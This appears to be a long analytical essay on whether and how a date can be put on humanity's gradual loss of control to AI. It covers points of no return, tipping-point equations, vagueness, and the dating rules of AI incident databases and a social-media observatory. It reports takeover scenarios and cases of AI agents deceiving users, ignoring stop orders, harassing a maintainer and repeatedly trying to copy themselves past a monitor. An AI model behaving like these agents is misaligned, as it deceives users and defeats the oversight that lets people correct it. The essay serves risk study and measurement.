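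One reply is that successful resistance in one country may simply weaken it, since Christiano predicts that states which slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. Another is that AI-enhanced security forces could contain a revolution, which Jedlička notes is an assumption Kulveit and colleagues make. The Luddites are also an awkward example, because their revolt had little lasting effect even though the government needed human soldiers to suppress it.

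Both sides underestimate how much timing matters. People who resist early still have labour to withdraw and officials who sympathise with them, but by the time people feel the loss, they may have neither. Jedlička accepts that control could erode gradually for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts the process. Such an uprising would have a date, but if it failed, people would only then discover that they had already lost control.

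Others expect people to get a warning. 80,000 Hours lists the possibility that advanced AI will help people solve the problem of gradual loss of control, if they avoid its other dangers. A minister could ask an honest AI adviser whether a proposed reform would leave ministers powerless, and a shareholder could ask the same about a merger. Their own power would be at stake, so they would have a reason to act on the answer even if they didn't care about humanity.

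This is a strong objection to any story in which nobody sees what is coming, but a weaker one where everyone sees it and competition keeps them from stopping. Suppose two rival companies both have honest AI advisers. One tells its AI to make the company as strong as possible. The other does the same but insists that its human directors stay in charge. If waiting for the directors slows every decision, the first company wins. But the second company's directors might keep only the right to set goals and dismiss the AI once a year, which would hardly slow the company. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how much profit a company loses by keeping people in charge, since investors could accept losing 1 per cent, but probably not 30.

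Taking advice can also transfer influence by itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person and an AI that can only talk. A fraction of the person's behaviour follows the AI's advice, and the rest follows the person's own habits. Following the advice today raises that fraction tomorrow. The paper measures the person's power by the results they can guarantee whatever the AI tells them, and in the model this power shrinks without the person feeling a loss.

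The model also shows, with some invented numbers, why such a loss is hard to date. Suppose ε starts at 10 per cent, and each week the adviser gains 2 per cent of whatever the person still decides alone. ε reaches 49.9 per cent in week 29 and 50.9 per cent in week 30. The adviser then has the larger share, but nothing else sets week 30 apart from the weeks before it. The model counts the loss as smaller when the adviser is benevolent, so the person may be better off. They would still have less control, and would be less able to notice if the adviser changed.

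### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson finds the thesis convincing only if the AI is misaligned or a few people end up with the power. If AI does what its developers want and sensibly settles conflicts between their wishes, Davidson worries much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that a corrigible AI, roughly one that lets people correct it and helps them do so, would solve this problem.

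Whether they are right depends on whom the AI serves. If the finance ministry's AI served the minister personally, one person would gain enormous power, and other officials would have strong reasons to resist. But it could instead serve the ministry, meeting its targets and protecting its budget while successive ministers sign what it produces. People would then lose influence even though the AI was instructed to serve the institution and did so.

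A sceptic can ask why ministers would give an AI goals that make them irrelevant. Some might knowingly accept this if it kept them powerful for the rest of their careers. Others may already have less choice than their titles suggest, since a prime minister or chief executive who works against the organisation's interests rarely lasts long. These answers are plausible, but they explain a partial loss of control better than a total one, because a few well-placed people who valued their own power and had good advice would be enough to keep some power in human hands.

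Part of this dispute is about the word "misaligned". Christiano says both halves of his essay describe what happens if people fail to align AI with its operators' intentions. His slow scenario therefore assumes misaligned AI from the start, while Kulveit and colleagues claim that theirs doesn't require it. If the process requires a misaligned model, an investigator could in principle find that model and the date its developers trained or released it. If obedient systems are enough, there may be no such model to find.

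### How could the thesis be wrong?

An account that predicts no particular event is hard to refute. If people still seem to be in charge in 2040, a supporter can say that the loss is under way, or that it has happened and nobody has noticed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might cede authority before anyone detects the decline, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. A reader of the version of the paper posted online as *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more definite empirical claims.

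In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Cowen argues that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, but that societies seldom unite this way. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against people either, and thinks lasting checks and balances are much more likely.

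Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on collusion, because companies that compete fiercely can all replace their staff. Cowen's question about the starting point is harder to answer, because nobody can date the loss of something people never had. Supporters can reply that people have some influence now and would have less later, but they then need a way to measure influence at both times. Kasirzadeh faces a similar complaint that her accumulative model is too complex to be useful. She replies that complexity is a reason to monitor more carefully, but leaves the choice of thresholds to later work.

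Individual steps of the argument are easier to test than the whole. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments should become less responsive to voters as they rely less on human workers and taxpayers, even where elections remain free. If wages fell to a small share of income in several democracies, and twenty years later voters there could still raise taxes on AI companies and dismiss governments that refused, the explicit controls would have survived without the support that Kulveit and colleagues think they need.

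## Can a gradual process have a point of no return?

The finance ministry lost control of the budget over several years, and even complete records would show no decisive act. There may still have been a last day when somebody could have stopped the process. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that this is the date to plan around. He defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. An AI might not take political control until years later.

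Kokotajlo describes three situations in which he thinks it may already be too late, even though no AI rules anyone. In the first, a superhuman AI agent is still confined to a sealed environment, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. In the second, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy, their capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

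He builds on a remark by Toby Ord in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the last time people could have done something about it. For an asteroid, that is the last day they could have launched a mission to deflect it or started storing enough food. By this definition, the catastrophe happens while the asteroid is still on its way and before anyone has died.

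The idea is harder to apply than the asteroid example suggests. An asteroid doesn't respond to anything people say, so engineers can work backwards from the date of impact to find the point of no return. In the case of the sealed agent, the obstacle is other people. The rival developers could still decide not to release their systems, so humanity as a whole has a way out, even though those trying to persuade them have run out of options. Whether the point of no return has passed depends on whether one treats the rivals' behaviour as a choice they could still make or as a fixed fact.

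Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* draws a precedent from colonial history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, although world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo argues that nobody in the year 1000 could have said whose culture would dominate the world, but that by 1700 other societies could do little to change the outcome. An economic boom might therefore come too late to serve as a warning about AI.

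The example also shows how imprecise such dates are, since Kokotajlo's two reference years are seven centuries apart. Some losses are later reversed, as when India regained its independence in 1947. A loss reversed after two centuries is still permanent for the generations in between, so a point of no return has to be defined over a time horizon. Kokotajlo doubts that the point of no return will be a single day. He expects an extended period in which people gradually lose influence, and says it may have begun years ago.

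### Russell's two transitions

Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* reports a related distinction that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drew on a podcast in 2026. Russell uses "loss-of-control transition" for the change after which people no longer have a say in what happens. An earlier transition, which is much harder to perceive, happens when the time left until loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people Russell talks to believe that this earlier transition has already happened. Gardels's headline goes further than Russell, who speaks of the loss-of-control transition itself as still ahead.

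Suppose that loss of control is five years away and a solution is eight years away. Russell's earlier transition has then passed, but a pause that delayed the loss by four years would undo it, because people would then have nine years to find a solution that takes eight. The transition is a point of no return only if nobody can slow AI development or speed up the research.

Russell gives some reason to fear that nobody can stop. He argues that if one chief executive stopped alone, the investors would fire that person and no good would come of it. He says the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Another chief executive told him that governments won't step in until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Still, both of the times Russell compares are forecasts, and one is for research that he says the companies are hardly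 doing. He is also reporting the opinions of people he talks to, not the results of a survey.

### How good a chance is good enough?

Let R(t) be the best chance of keeping or regaining control that any plan still available at time t would give. A plan includes what to do later if things go well or badly. Suppose we choose a threshold, the lowest chance that still counts as acceptable. The point of no return is the first time after which R stays below that threshold.

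Suppose R falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over eight years. It reaches 0.5 after four years and 0.2 after seven. Two people who agree on every fact but choose these two thresholds would date the point of no return three years apart. If R instead falls by the same amount in a week, it reaches 0.5 in the middle of the fourth day and 0.2 early on the seventh. Their dates would then be less than three days apart, which hardly matters for a history. In general, the gap between the dates is the difference between the thresholds divided by the rate at which R falls.

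A gradual process can have a point of no return, but its date depends partly on how much risk people will accept. The phrase can also mislead people planning careers. When R falls steadily, nothing special happens at 0.2, and a one-in-five chance of keeping control of the future would still justify a great deal of work.

Kokotajlo's definition differs slightly from this one because it concerns how much people can improve their chances. If alignment turned out to be easy, R might be 0.99 while the chance of success without further effort was 0.98. People could then barely reduce the risk, but only because little risk remained.

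Climate scientists have done a calculation with the same structure as the R(t) model. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) estimated the latest date governments can start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below 2 °C with a chosen probability. They used the results of many larger climate models to build a simplified model with random variation, then tested how delaying the cuts changed the chance of success.

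| Required chance of success | What governments do once they start | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Raise the share of renewable energy by 2 percentage points a year | 2022 |
| 67% | The same | 2035 |
| 67% | The same, and later remove large amounts of CO₂ from the air | 2042 |
| 67% | Raise the share by 5 points a year | 2045 |
| 67% | Stop all emissions at once | 2050s |

Uncertainty about the climate parameters moves these dates by a few years at most. Requiring a 95 per cent chance instead of 67 makes the date thirteen years earlier, and assuming that governments could stop all emissions at once moves it by at least fifteen years. By this calculation, the world in 2026 has nine years left if a 67 per cent chance is enough. If 95 per cent is required, it passed the point of no return in 2022, without any visible event to mark it.

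The last row of the table shows why "any action still open" needs a limit. Stopping all emissions overnight is physically possible, but no government would do it. The equivalent for AI is switching off every data centre tomorrow. If that counts as open, R may stay high until AI systems can physically prevent a shutdown. R may already be much lower if only politically realistic actions count, and reasonable people will disagree about what is realistic.

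### Why nobody can observe R

R depends on the best plan available, but people follow only one plan, so they can learn little about R from the outcome. If they regain control in 2040, R was above zero in 2039, but it may have been only 0.05 and they were lucky. If they fail, a better plan might have worked. Aengenheyster and colleagues could estimate their probabilities because they could simulate the same century repeatedly under different policies. Nobody has a comparable model of how governments, companies and AI systems would respond to each other. Even for the climate, Aengenheyster and colleagues expect that in practice people will recognise a crossed threshold only in hindsight.

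As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a high estimated probability that people have lost their influence for good does not establish that they have reached an irreversible endpoint.

R can also recover, which is why the definition requires it to stay below the threshold. A plan made today includes the best response to whatever happens tomorrow, so R can't rise on average, and it falls on average when people don't follow the best plan. But luck can raise it. Someone might discover a much easier way to align AI, or the Chernobyl-scale disaster that Russell's contact expects might lead governments to agree to a halt. A person who correctly measured R at 0.15 in 2030 would still not know whether the point of no return had passed, because that depends on what happens afterwards.

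R also depends on whether it counts actions that would have worked but that the staff had no reason to take. In the invented hospital case, switching off the agent would still have worked while the staff were looking for a human hacker, so R was high if it counts such actions and low if it doesn't. An investigator needs to count them to determine whether the system was still stoppable, but it is fairer to leave them out when judging whether the staff were negligent.

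### How a slow change can cause a sudden shift

Nothing in the definition of R explains why it would fall slowly or fast. One possibility is a tipping point, at which a slowly changing condition causes an abrupt shift that does not reverse when the condition is restored. A simple equation shows how this works:

dx/dt = x − x³ + p.

Let x measure who makes the important decisions in a society, with −1 meaning mostly people and +1 mostly AI, and let p be the economic pressure to automate. The left side of the equation is the speed at which x changes. The term x − x³ pulls x towards the nearer of −1 and +1. This assumes that each arrangement sustains itself: people who make decisions keep their skills, while organisations that leave decisions to AI lose the staff who could resume making them.

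The system starts with no pressure and with people in charge, at x = −1. As the pressure p rises slowly to 0.3, x moves only to about −0.79, and it returns to −1 if the pressure is removed. But once p passes about 0.385, no stable position remains on the human side, and x climbs to about 1.15. If p then falls back to 0.3, x only drops to about 1.13, and even with no pressure it stays at 1. To restore human decision-making, p would have to fall below −0.385, which might mean heavy subsidies for employing people.

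The shift begins when the pressure passes 0.385, but for a while afterward people can still stop it. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) draws the same distinction for the climate. It defines a tipping level as the amount of warming influence that would cause a given consequence if it lasted long enough, and a point of no return as the climate state beyond which the consequence is inevitable even if that influence falls. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, the world can exceed a tipping level for a time without reaching the point of no return.

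Li, Ye and colleagues (2016), in *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation*, work out how long this window lasts in a closely related equation,

dX/dτ = −λX² + p₀ − Vτ.

Here X is the state of the system, τ is time, λ is a constant that measures curvature, and conditions worsen from p₀ at a constant rate V. The stable state disappears at what Li and colleagues call the breaking time. X then stays near its old value for a while before collapsing, and the interval between the breaking time and the point of no return is about 2.338 × (λV)^(−1/3). If conditions worsen eight times more slowly, the interval is twice as long. In one of their examples, researchers dilute a yeast population until it can no longer sustain itself. After the population starts to crash, adding enough yeast in time would still save it.

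Li and colleagues place the point of no return at complete collapse, which assumes that people can apply a remedy of any strength. If the remedy is weaker, the point comes sooner. In the equation for human decisions, if people can only remove the pressure, bringing p back to 0, they must act before x passes 0, because beyond that the system moves to the AI side by itself. If they can push p down to −0.3, they have until x reaches about 0.34. If they can hold p below −0.385, they can recover from any position, so the equation has no point of no return.

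Whether society behaves like this is an open question. If the equation were dx/dt = p − x, x would follow the pressure up and down, and people could undo automation by restoring the old conditions. The loss of skills and tax revenue described by supporters of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis gives some reason to expect a self-sustaining arrangement, but it does not show that the effect is strong enough to produce a sudden shift. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out, Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as a research priority, so they do not claim to know where the thresholds are. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that the idea of tipping points oversimplifies natural and human systems and conveys urgency without giving people a useful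 basis for action.

### When early-warning signs fail

A system approaching this kind of shift recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. In the equation for human decisions, disturbances fade less than half as fast at a pressure of 0.3 as at zero, and near 0.385 they hardly fade at all. To find critical slowing down in data, researchers look for larger fluctuations (rising variance) and for successive measurements that are more alike (rising autocorrelation).

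*Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists the method's assumptions, each of which has failed in some documented case. The system must start from a fixed resting point, the slowing must show up in whatever people measure, and the old state must end because it has become unstable. But a large enough shock can end a stable state. Even with no pressure, an event that pushed x from −1 past 0 would move society to the AI side without any slowing beforehand.

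A system can also shift because conditions change faster than it can follow, which is called rate-induced tipping. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that this involves no loss of stability, so there is less reason to expect the usual warning signs, rising variance and autocorrelation. The evidence about these signs is mixed. The same paper cites a model in which both rose before the system came closest to the critical speed, but *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) found that they rose only some time after conditions had been changing fastest.

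Tipping caused by the speed of change may be the most relevant kind for AI. A ministry that automates its budget over thirty years can train new officials to check the system's work. One that does it in five may lose its experienced staff before it has trained replacements. Both end up with the same amount of automation, so an alarm triggered by that amount would go off in both ministries or in neither.

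Warnings may also come too late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many interacting variables, warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point, much later than a one-variable equation would suggest. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that hive temperature gave no useful warning of honey bee colonies collapsing, and hive temperature is far easier to measure than human influence over society.

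Slowing down can also give false alarms, because it can precede changes that are not catastrophic and some kinds of random variation look like it. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* describes work by Boettiger and Hastings, who found more false positives in simulated systems that had tipped purely by chance. A historian who studied only societies that had collapsed could similarly mistake a run of bad luck just before the collapse for a warning.

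### Is there a last day of control?

If R falls smoothly, looking for an exact date raises an old puzzle about vague words. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so two grains don't make a heap either, nor do three, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to the unclear boundaries of words such as "heap" and "bald".

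"In control" is a term of this kind. The finance ministers controlled the budget on 10 January 2028 and plainly did not control it in May 2036. Yet a single day never seems to make the difference between controlling a budget and not controlling it. If it never does, they still controlled the budget on 11 January 2028 and on every later day, including those in May 2036. This is a contradiction, so something in the argument must be wrong. People easily confuse three claims here: that no exact boundary exists, that one exists but nobody can know where it is, and that its location is a matter of convention.

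Epistemicism, or the epistemic theory, is one of the most popular accounts of vagueness, according to Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018). It holds that vague words have sharp boundaries but people don't know where they are. On this view, there would be a last day of control, perhaps 14 October 2033, but no investigation could identify it. This solves the puzzle because a single day would make the difference. But it is hard to explain why the last day would be the 14th rather than the 15th if nothing of interest happened on either.

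Others say that nothing settles it. Varzi (2003), in an encyclopedia article also called *Vagueness*, observes that neither our concept of baldness nor our use of the word specifies an exact number of hairs. Supervaluationism accordingly counts a statement as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its vague words precise. "The ministers had lost control by May 2036" passes this test. "They lost control in 2033" is true on some ways and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. Oddly, "there was a last day of control" is true, because every precise version has one, even though no one can truly say of any particular day that it was the last.

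A convention can set a date for a gradual change. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although nobody changes much overnight. Lawmakers have reasons to choose 18 over 8, but hardly any to choose it over 18 and one week. A government could similarly declare that a ministry has lost control once it fails two exercises in drawing up a budget without AI. Everyone would then know the date, but it would not mark a sudden change in the ministry.

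More evidence helps only with some kinds of uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness notes that most borderline questions that one method can't answer could be answered by another, while a few can't be answered by any method. If a hospital's shutdown drill worked on 18 March and failed on 20 March, a better log might show when the agent disabled the switch. For the ministry, even a record of every meeting and message might not settle the year.

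The same holds for R. If it falls steadily over eight years, two people with all the facts can still disagree about the date by three years, and only agreeing on a threshold will settle the matter. If it falls within a week, the choice of threshold changes the date by a few days at most, but nobody may know which week it was. Bostrom's patient AI could leave people in that position, since R could fall sharply at some point during years of apparently good behaviour. Even with all the facts, R might not have an exact value if it depends on whether rival companies would have accepted an agreement that nobody ever offered them.

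## How do AI incident databases and reporting laws assign dates?

When the facts don't determine a date, a convention can, and AI already has some conventions for dating incidents. Editors of incident databases need a date for every record, and lawmakers have to decide when a company's time to report an incident begins. Their rules affect which dates will be on file when someone tries to date a loss of control, though neither group wrote them for that purpose.

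### One date for each incident

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near harms involving AI, and human editors write its records. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) sets out the editors' current rules, which date from 1 October. Under these rules, a report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing, and keeps its own publication date. An incident is the editors' short account of what happened, and many reports may support it. A later lawsuit or official inquiry normally becomes another report on the same incident.

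Each incident gets one date. The editor goes down a list of six options and takes the first that the evidence supports.

| Order | Date to use | Example or condition | Nearest kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harmful event | A lawyer files a defective motion | Harm date |
| 2 | The first harm in an ongoing episode | The earliest documented discriminatory decision | Harm date |
| 3 | The earliest identifiable event in a bounded series | The first transaction in a single operation | Harm date, or sometimes onset date |
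| 4 | A lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation | Only if nobody can establish the underlying date | Some time after detection |
| 5 | The first public report of harm | Only after a reasonable search | Disclosure date |
| 6 | Publication of the main source | A last resort | Disclosure date or later |

The list dates incidents by their harm, so it usually doesn't record the onset. When a lawyer files a motion citing cases that an AI invented, the date is the day of filing, although the AI invented them earlier. For a deepfake, it is the day someone first distributed the video. In the hypothetical hospital case, an editor would choose 12 March, when the agent deleted the clinic's appointments. The description might mention the stored passwords of 2 March and the forbidden account of 9 March. If the hospital group's statement on 8 April had given no dates, the editor would probably use 8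 April, 37 days after the onset.

Using a newspaper's publication date when the day of the harm is unknown is reasonable in an archive, where dates mainly help people find things, but it causes trouble when somebody treats the dates as measurements. The date field looks the same in either case. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add an explanatory note when they fall back on the date of a lawsuit or investigation, and they recommend keeping the sentence in a source that ties the event to a day. A researcher who downloads only the dates loses these explanations. The field also can't record an interval, so an editor who knew that a hospital lost control of an AI system between 18 and 20 March would have to pick a day.

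Counts of new records depend on a further date, which is when editors added each incident to the database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database gained 148 incidents between the start of May and the end of July 2026. That count covers incidents added in those months, whenever they happened, so a rise could reflect more work by editors rather than more incidents.

### What never gets a date

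To create an incident, an editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting. An AI system must have played a real part, which the editor checks by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. Someone must have been harmed or nearly harmed, and at least one source must support the essentials.

Anything that describes a danger without such an event is an issue, which the guide defines as an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Examples include a paper showing that a type of model is open to attack and a study that reports a pattern across many cases without identifying them. Forecasts and general criticism of a technology don't qualify as incidents either. The incident date is part of the incident record, so an issue has only the publication dates of its sources.

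A harm requirement would leave out much of what happened at the invented finance ministry. Letting an AI approve payments in September 2029 harmed nobody, and neither did the hiring freeze of 2031. An editor might record an incident in May 2036, when ministers abandoned their plan for care homes because of the AI's forecast, but only if residents suffered from the lack of money. That date would be four years after the last successful override, and the record would describe a funding decision that readers might not connect to control.

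The rule makes sense because an archive that gave incident numbers to trends would have no way to separate one trend from the next, and would count many harms twice. But nearly everything that supporters of the gradual account would want to record happens before anyone can identify a victim.

The database can also miss behaviour that built-in safeguards stop, because an event counts as a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the injury. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Suppose a company's monitor blocks a model's first forty attempts to copy itself over a month, then misses the forty-first. The database would probably have no record of those forty attempts, though they are the best available evidence of when the behaviour began.

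What counts as built in is not always obvious. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and an organisation's routines, yet the worker who cuts the robot's power counts as external. Editors could disagree, for example, about the agents that set off OpenAI's alarm in July 2026. One editor could treat the alarm as part of the system, which would suggest leaving the case out, while another could treat the staff who shut the agents down as outsiders who prevented harm. Under the guide, failures confined to testing are also presumed not to be incidents, so a model that broke out of one sealed environment into another and harmed nobody would normally not be recorded.

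### Two slow scandals

The AI Incident Database can record slow harms once they have victims. In the Netherlands, the tax authority falsely accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because an algorithm treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. The database's *Dutch families* page dates the case to 1 September 2018, lists six reports, and gives no reason for the date.

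The authority had been using its risk-scoring system since 2013. Under the current guide, the right date would be that of the earliest documented discriminatory decision, the example Atherton and McGregor give for an ongoing episode. Dutch journalists brought the scandal to wide attention in September 2018, so the recorded date looks like a disclosure date, and the "1" appears to be a placeholder for a month. Both are inferences, but if they are right, anyone who reads the entry as the start of the harm dates it about five years too late.

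Changing the date from 2018 to 2013 would not fully correct it, because 2013 is when the system started, not when it first caused harm. The algorithm was only part of the cause, so dating the first harm would require finding the first family that officials would have left alone without it, which may be impossible from the surviving files.

The AI Incident Database dates Australia's Robodebt scheme (*Incident 57*) to 1 July 2015, again without giving a reason. Under the scheme, hundreds of thousands of people were wrongly told that they owed money to the welfare agency, often because an automated system had averaged a year's income over fortnights in which they had earned much less. The oldest press reports on the incident's page are from 2016, so this time the date comes before the news. Australia's financial year starts on 1 July, which suggests that an editor took the date from the start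 of a government programme.

The record's 39 reports include other dates. According to one, the government rolled the programme out in mid-2016. The headline of another refers to a leak showing that unlawful debts went back before 2015. All of these dates could be correct, because officials may have used an unlawful method first, then begun to automate it, and only later applied it across the country. A lawyer acting for the victims would want the date of the first unlawful debt, while someone studying automation would want the day staff stopped checking the calculation, which none of the dates on the page clearly marks.

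Robodebt may not belong in a history of AI. According to a note on the same page, from a classification scheme by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the system does not meet the center's definition of AI and was probably a set of fixed rules. A researcher who followed that definition would leave out the record and its dates.

In both scandals, people eventually received wrong bills, and lawsuits or inquiries then forced officials to search their files. A loss of influence over a budget or a culture may never leave anyone with such a bill or lead to a lawsuit or inquiry.

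### Dates that follow the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger collection with almost no human editing. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to report the same event. Language models then label each group that involves AI as an incident if the AI led to actual harm, or as a hazard if it plausibly could. The models also classify each article separately, and the group takes the majority label, so an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles and looks for similar records to merge.

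The unit is therefore a burst of news coverage. The software collects articles for four days after it first detects an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Four days is short for loss-of-control cases. In the Hugging Face case, five days passed between the first disclosure and the joint statement that traced the attack to OpenAI's models.

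The methodology for the OECD's *AIM* sets out no rule for dating records, but the records suggest that dates follow news coverage. The *AIM* page listed about 18,700 records in early November 2026. One, dated 30 October 2026, concerns a Canadian football coach who used AI to make sexual images of players. The police arrested him in 2025, but the record dates from when his sentencing was in the news. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, news of the sentencing would count as a late report on an older incident.

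Some events also appear more than once. Two records from 30 October concern the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One classifies the theft as an AI incident because the hackers reportedly used AI to find weaknesses and launder the money. The other covers Elon Musk's warning that AI agents might one day carry out such thefts by themselves, and includes an explanatory note that no AI was involved in the Binance hack. The records therefore conflict on whether the theft could be used to date the first major AI-assisted robbery.

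Unlike the AI Incident Database, the monitor dates general warnings. For example, it lists a hazard dated 29 October 2026 about Dutch debt collectors, who are increasingly using AI to decide whom to pursue. The AI Incident Database would exclude a gradual change like this. The date is the day the Dutch data protection authority's warning made the news, so it doesn't show when debt collectors began to rely on AI. With enough records like this one, a historian could chart when people became worried, but would need other evidence to chart when the worry was justified.

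### Counting posts on X

In *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London tried a source closer to the behaviour.

They collected posts in which users of AI products shared screenshots of, or links to, conversations that went wrong. The Centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which started in February 2026 with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tracks such cases.

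The study covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception or shock, and found 3,391,950 that contained an image or a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded most of them and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these along with their images and scored each from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A score of 5 means the post has clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and an ordinary mistake is a less likely explanation, although the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. The model scored 895 posts at 5 or higher. Removing duplicates and experiments left 698 incidents.

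Most of these cases are weak, since 516 of the 698 scored exactly 5 and only one reached 8. In that one, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected it. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored several orders to stop. These are losses of control over a single run, which Stix and colleagues would call Deviations, so the total of 698 is not a count of steps towards a takeover.

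To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their scores with Claude's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their combined judgement was 0.77. This is encouraging for a sample of that size and shows that Claude scores posts much as an expert would, but neither can tell for certain from a screenshot whether a post is genuine.

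Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe no separate step for working out when an incident happened, so their daily counts seem to follow the dates of the posts. If an agent wipes a hard drive, the user will probably notice and complain within hours, but deception can go unnoticed for much longer. One user reported that xAI's chatbot Grok had spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers for edits the user had submitted. This counts as one incident, probably dated close to the day the user found out or complained, so the daily counts don't show the months of deception before it.

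Removing duplicates also affects the dates. The software groups posts that describe an event in similar language, then merges groups that involve the same product and the same type of action within 60 days if their wording is close enough. It could therefore count two people's reports of losing files to the same coding agent in the same month as one incident, or count an old screenshot that resurfaces after three months as a new one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that errors of both kinds may remain, and checked 14 widely shared cases by hand.

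### What a rising count can mean

The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, 4.9 times as many. The increase is far too large to be chance, but a test of statistical significance can't show why the count rose, and three different changes could have raised it.

Write the monthly count as

N = U × p × r,

where U is the number of times people use AI agents, p is the chance that an agent misbehaves in a given use, and r is the chance that somebody notices, posts convincing evidence and gets past the filters. Suppose that use doubled over the period and that r rose by 70 per cent because more people had learned to take screenshots of strange behaviour. The agents themselves would then need to have become only 1.44 times as likely to misbehave, since 2 × 1.7 × 1.44 is about 4.9. If use had tripled instead, p would have hardly changed.

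Shaffer Shane and colleagues try to address part of this problem by comparing incidents with complaints in general. Posts that passed the first filter rose by 1.7 times, and posts that only mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose by 1.3 times, so incidents grew much faster than complaints. The whole increase is therefore unlikely to have come from people talking more about bad AI. The comparison doesn't measure how much people used AI, and it can't rule out that people who complained in March attached better evidence than those who complained in October. The researchers mention changes in AI behaviour, greater use of agents, and more attention to well-documented cases as possible explanations.

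In later figures, the trend depends heavily on which months are compared. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August update, the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, and had identified 1,664 by 9 August. July's figure is nearly double June's but slightly below the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March. The daily average fell from about 10 in late winter to about 5 in June, then returned to about 10 in July. In the 30 days to 7 August it reached 11.3, above an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. New products, changes in how many people used them, and publicity around the Hugging Face incident in the second half of July seem at least as likely to explain the swing as changes in AI agents' tendency to misbehave.

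A company can calculate an incident rate because it knows how many runs it reviewed. Anthropic found that six of 141,006 runs had broken into real organisations, or about one in 23,500. If it repeated the review on similar tests each month, a change in the rate would be evidence of a change in the models or the test environments. No outside body has an equivalent total for the public's use of AI.

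The Observatory's July count appears on the OECD's monitor as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), dated 29 August, the day after the Observatory published its update. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the total alone would be an "issue" rather than an incident, though editors could create records for individual cases. The same month of misbehaviour could therefore appear as 306 incidents in July, one at the end of August, or none.

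Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't claim that their method gives a complete count. They argue that databases built on news favour dramatic stories and can take weeks or months to add a case, whereas software could pick up a post within minutes. That speed is an advantage in an emergency, but the method depends on a user seeing the problem and posting about it, and a hidden deployment inside an AI company has no such user.

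### When the legal clock starts

Laws on AI incidents need a date for a narrower purpose. They require companies to report certain events within a fixed time, so it must be clear when that time begins.

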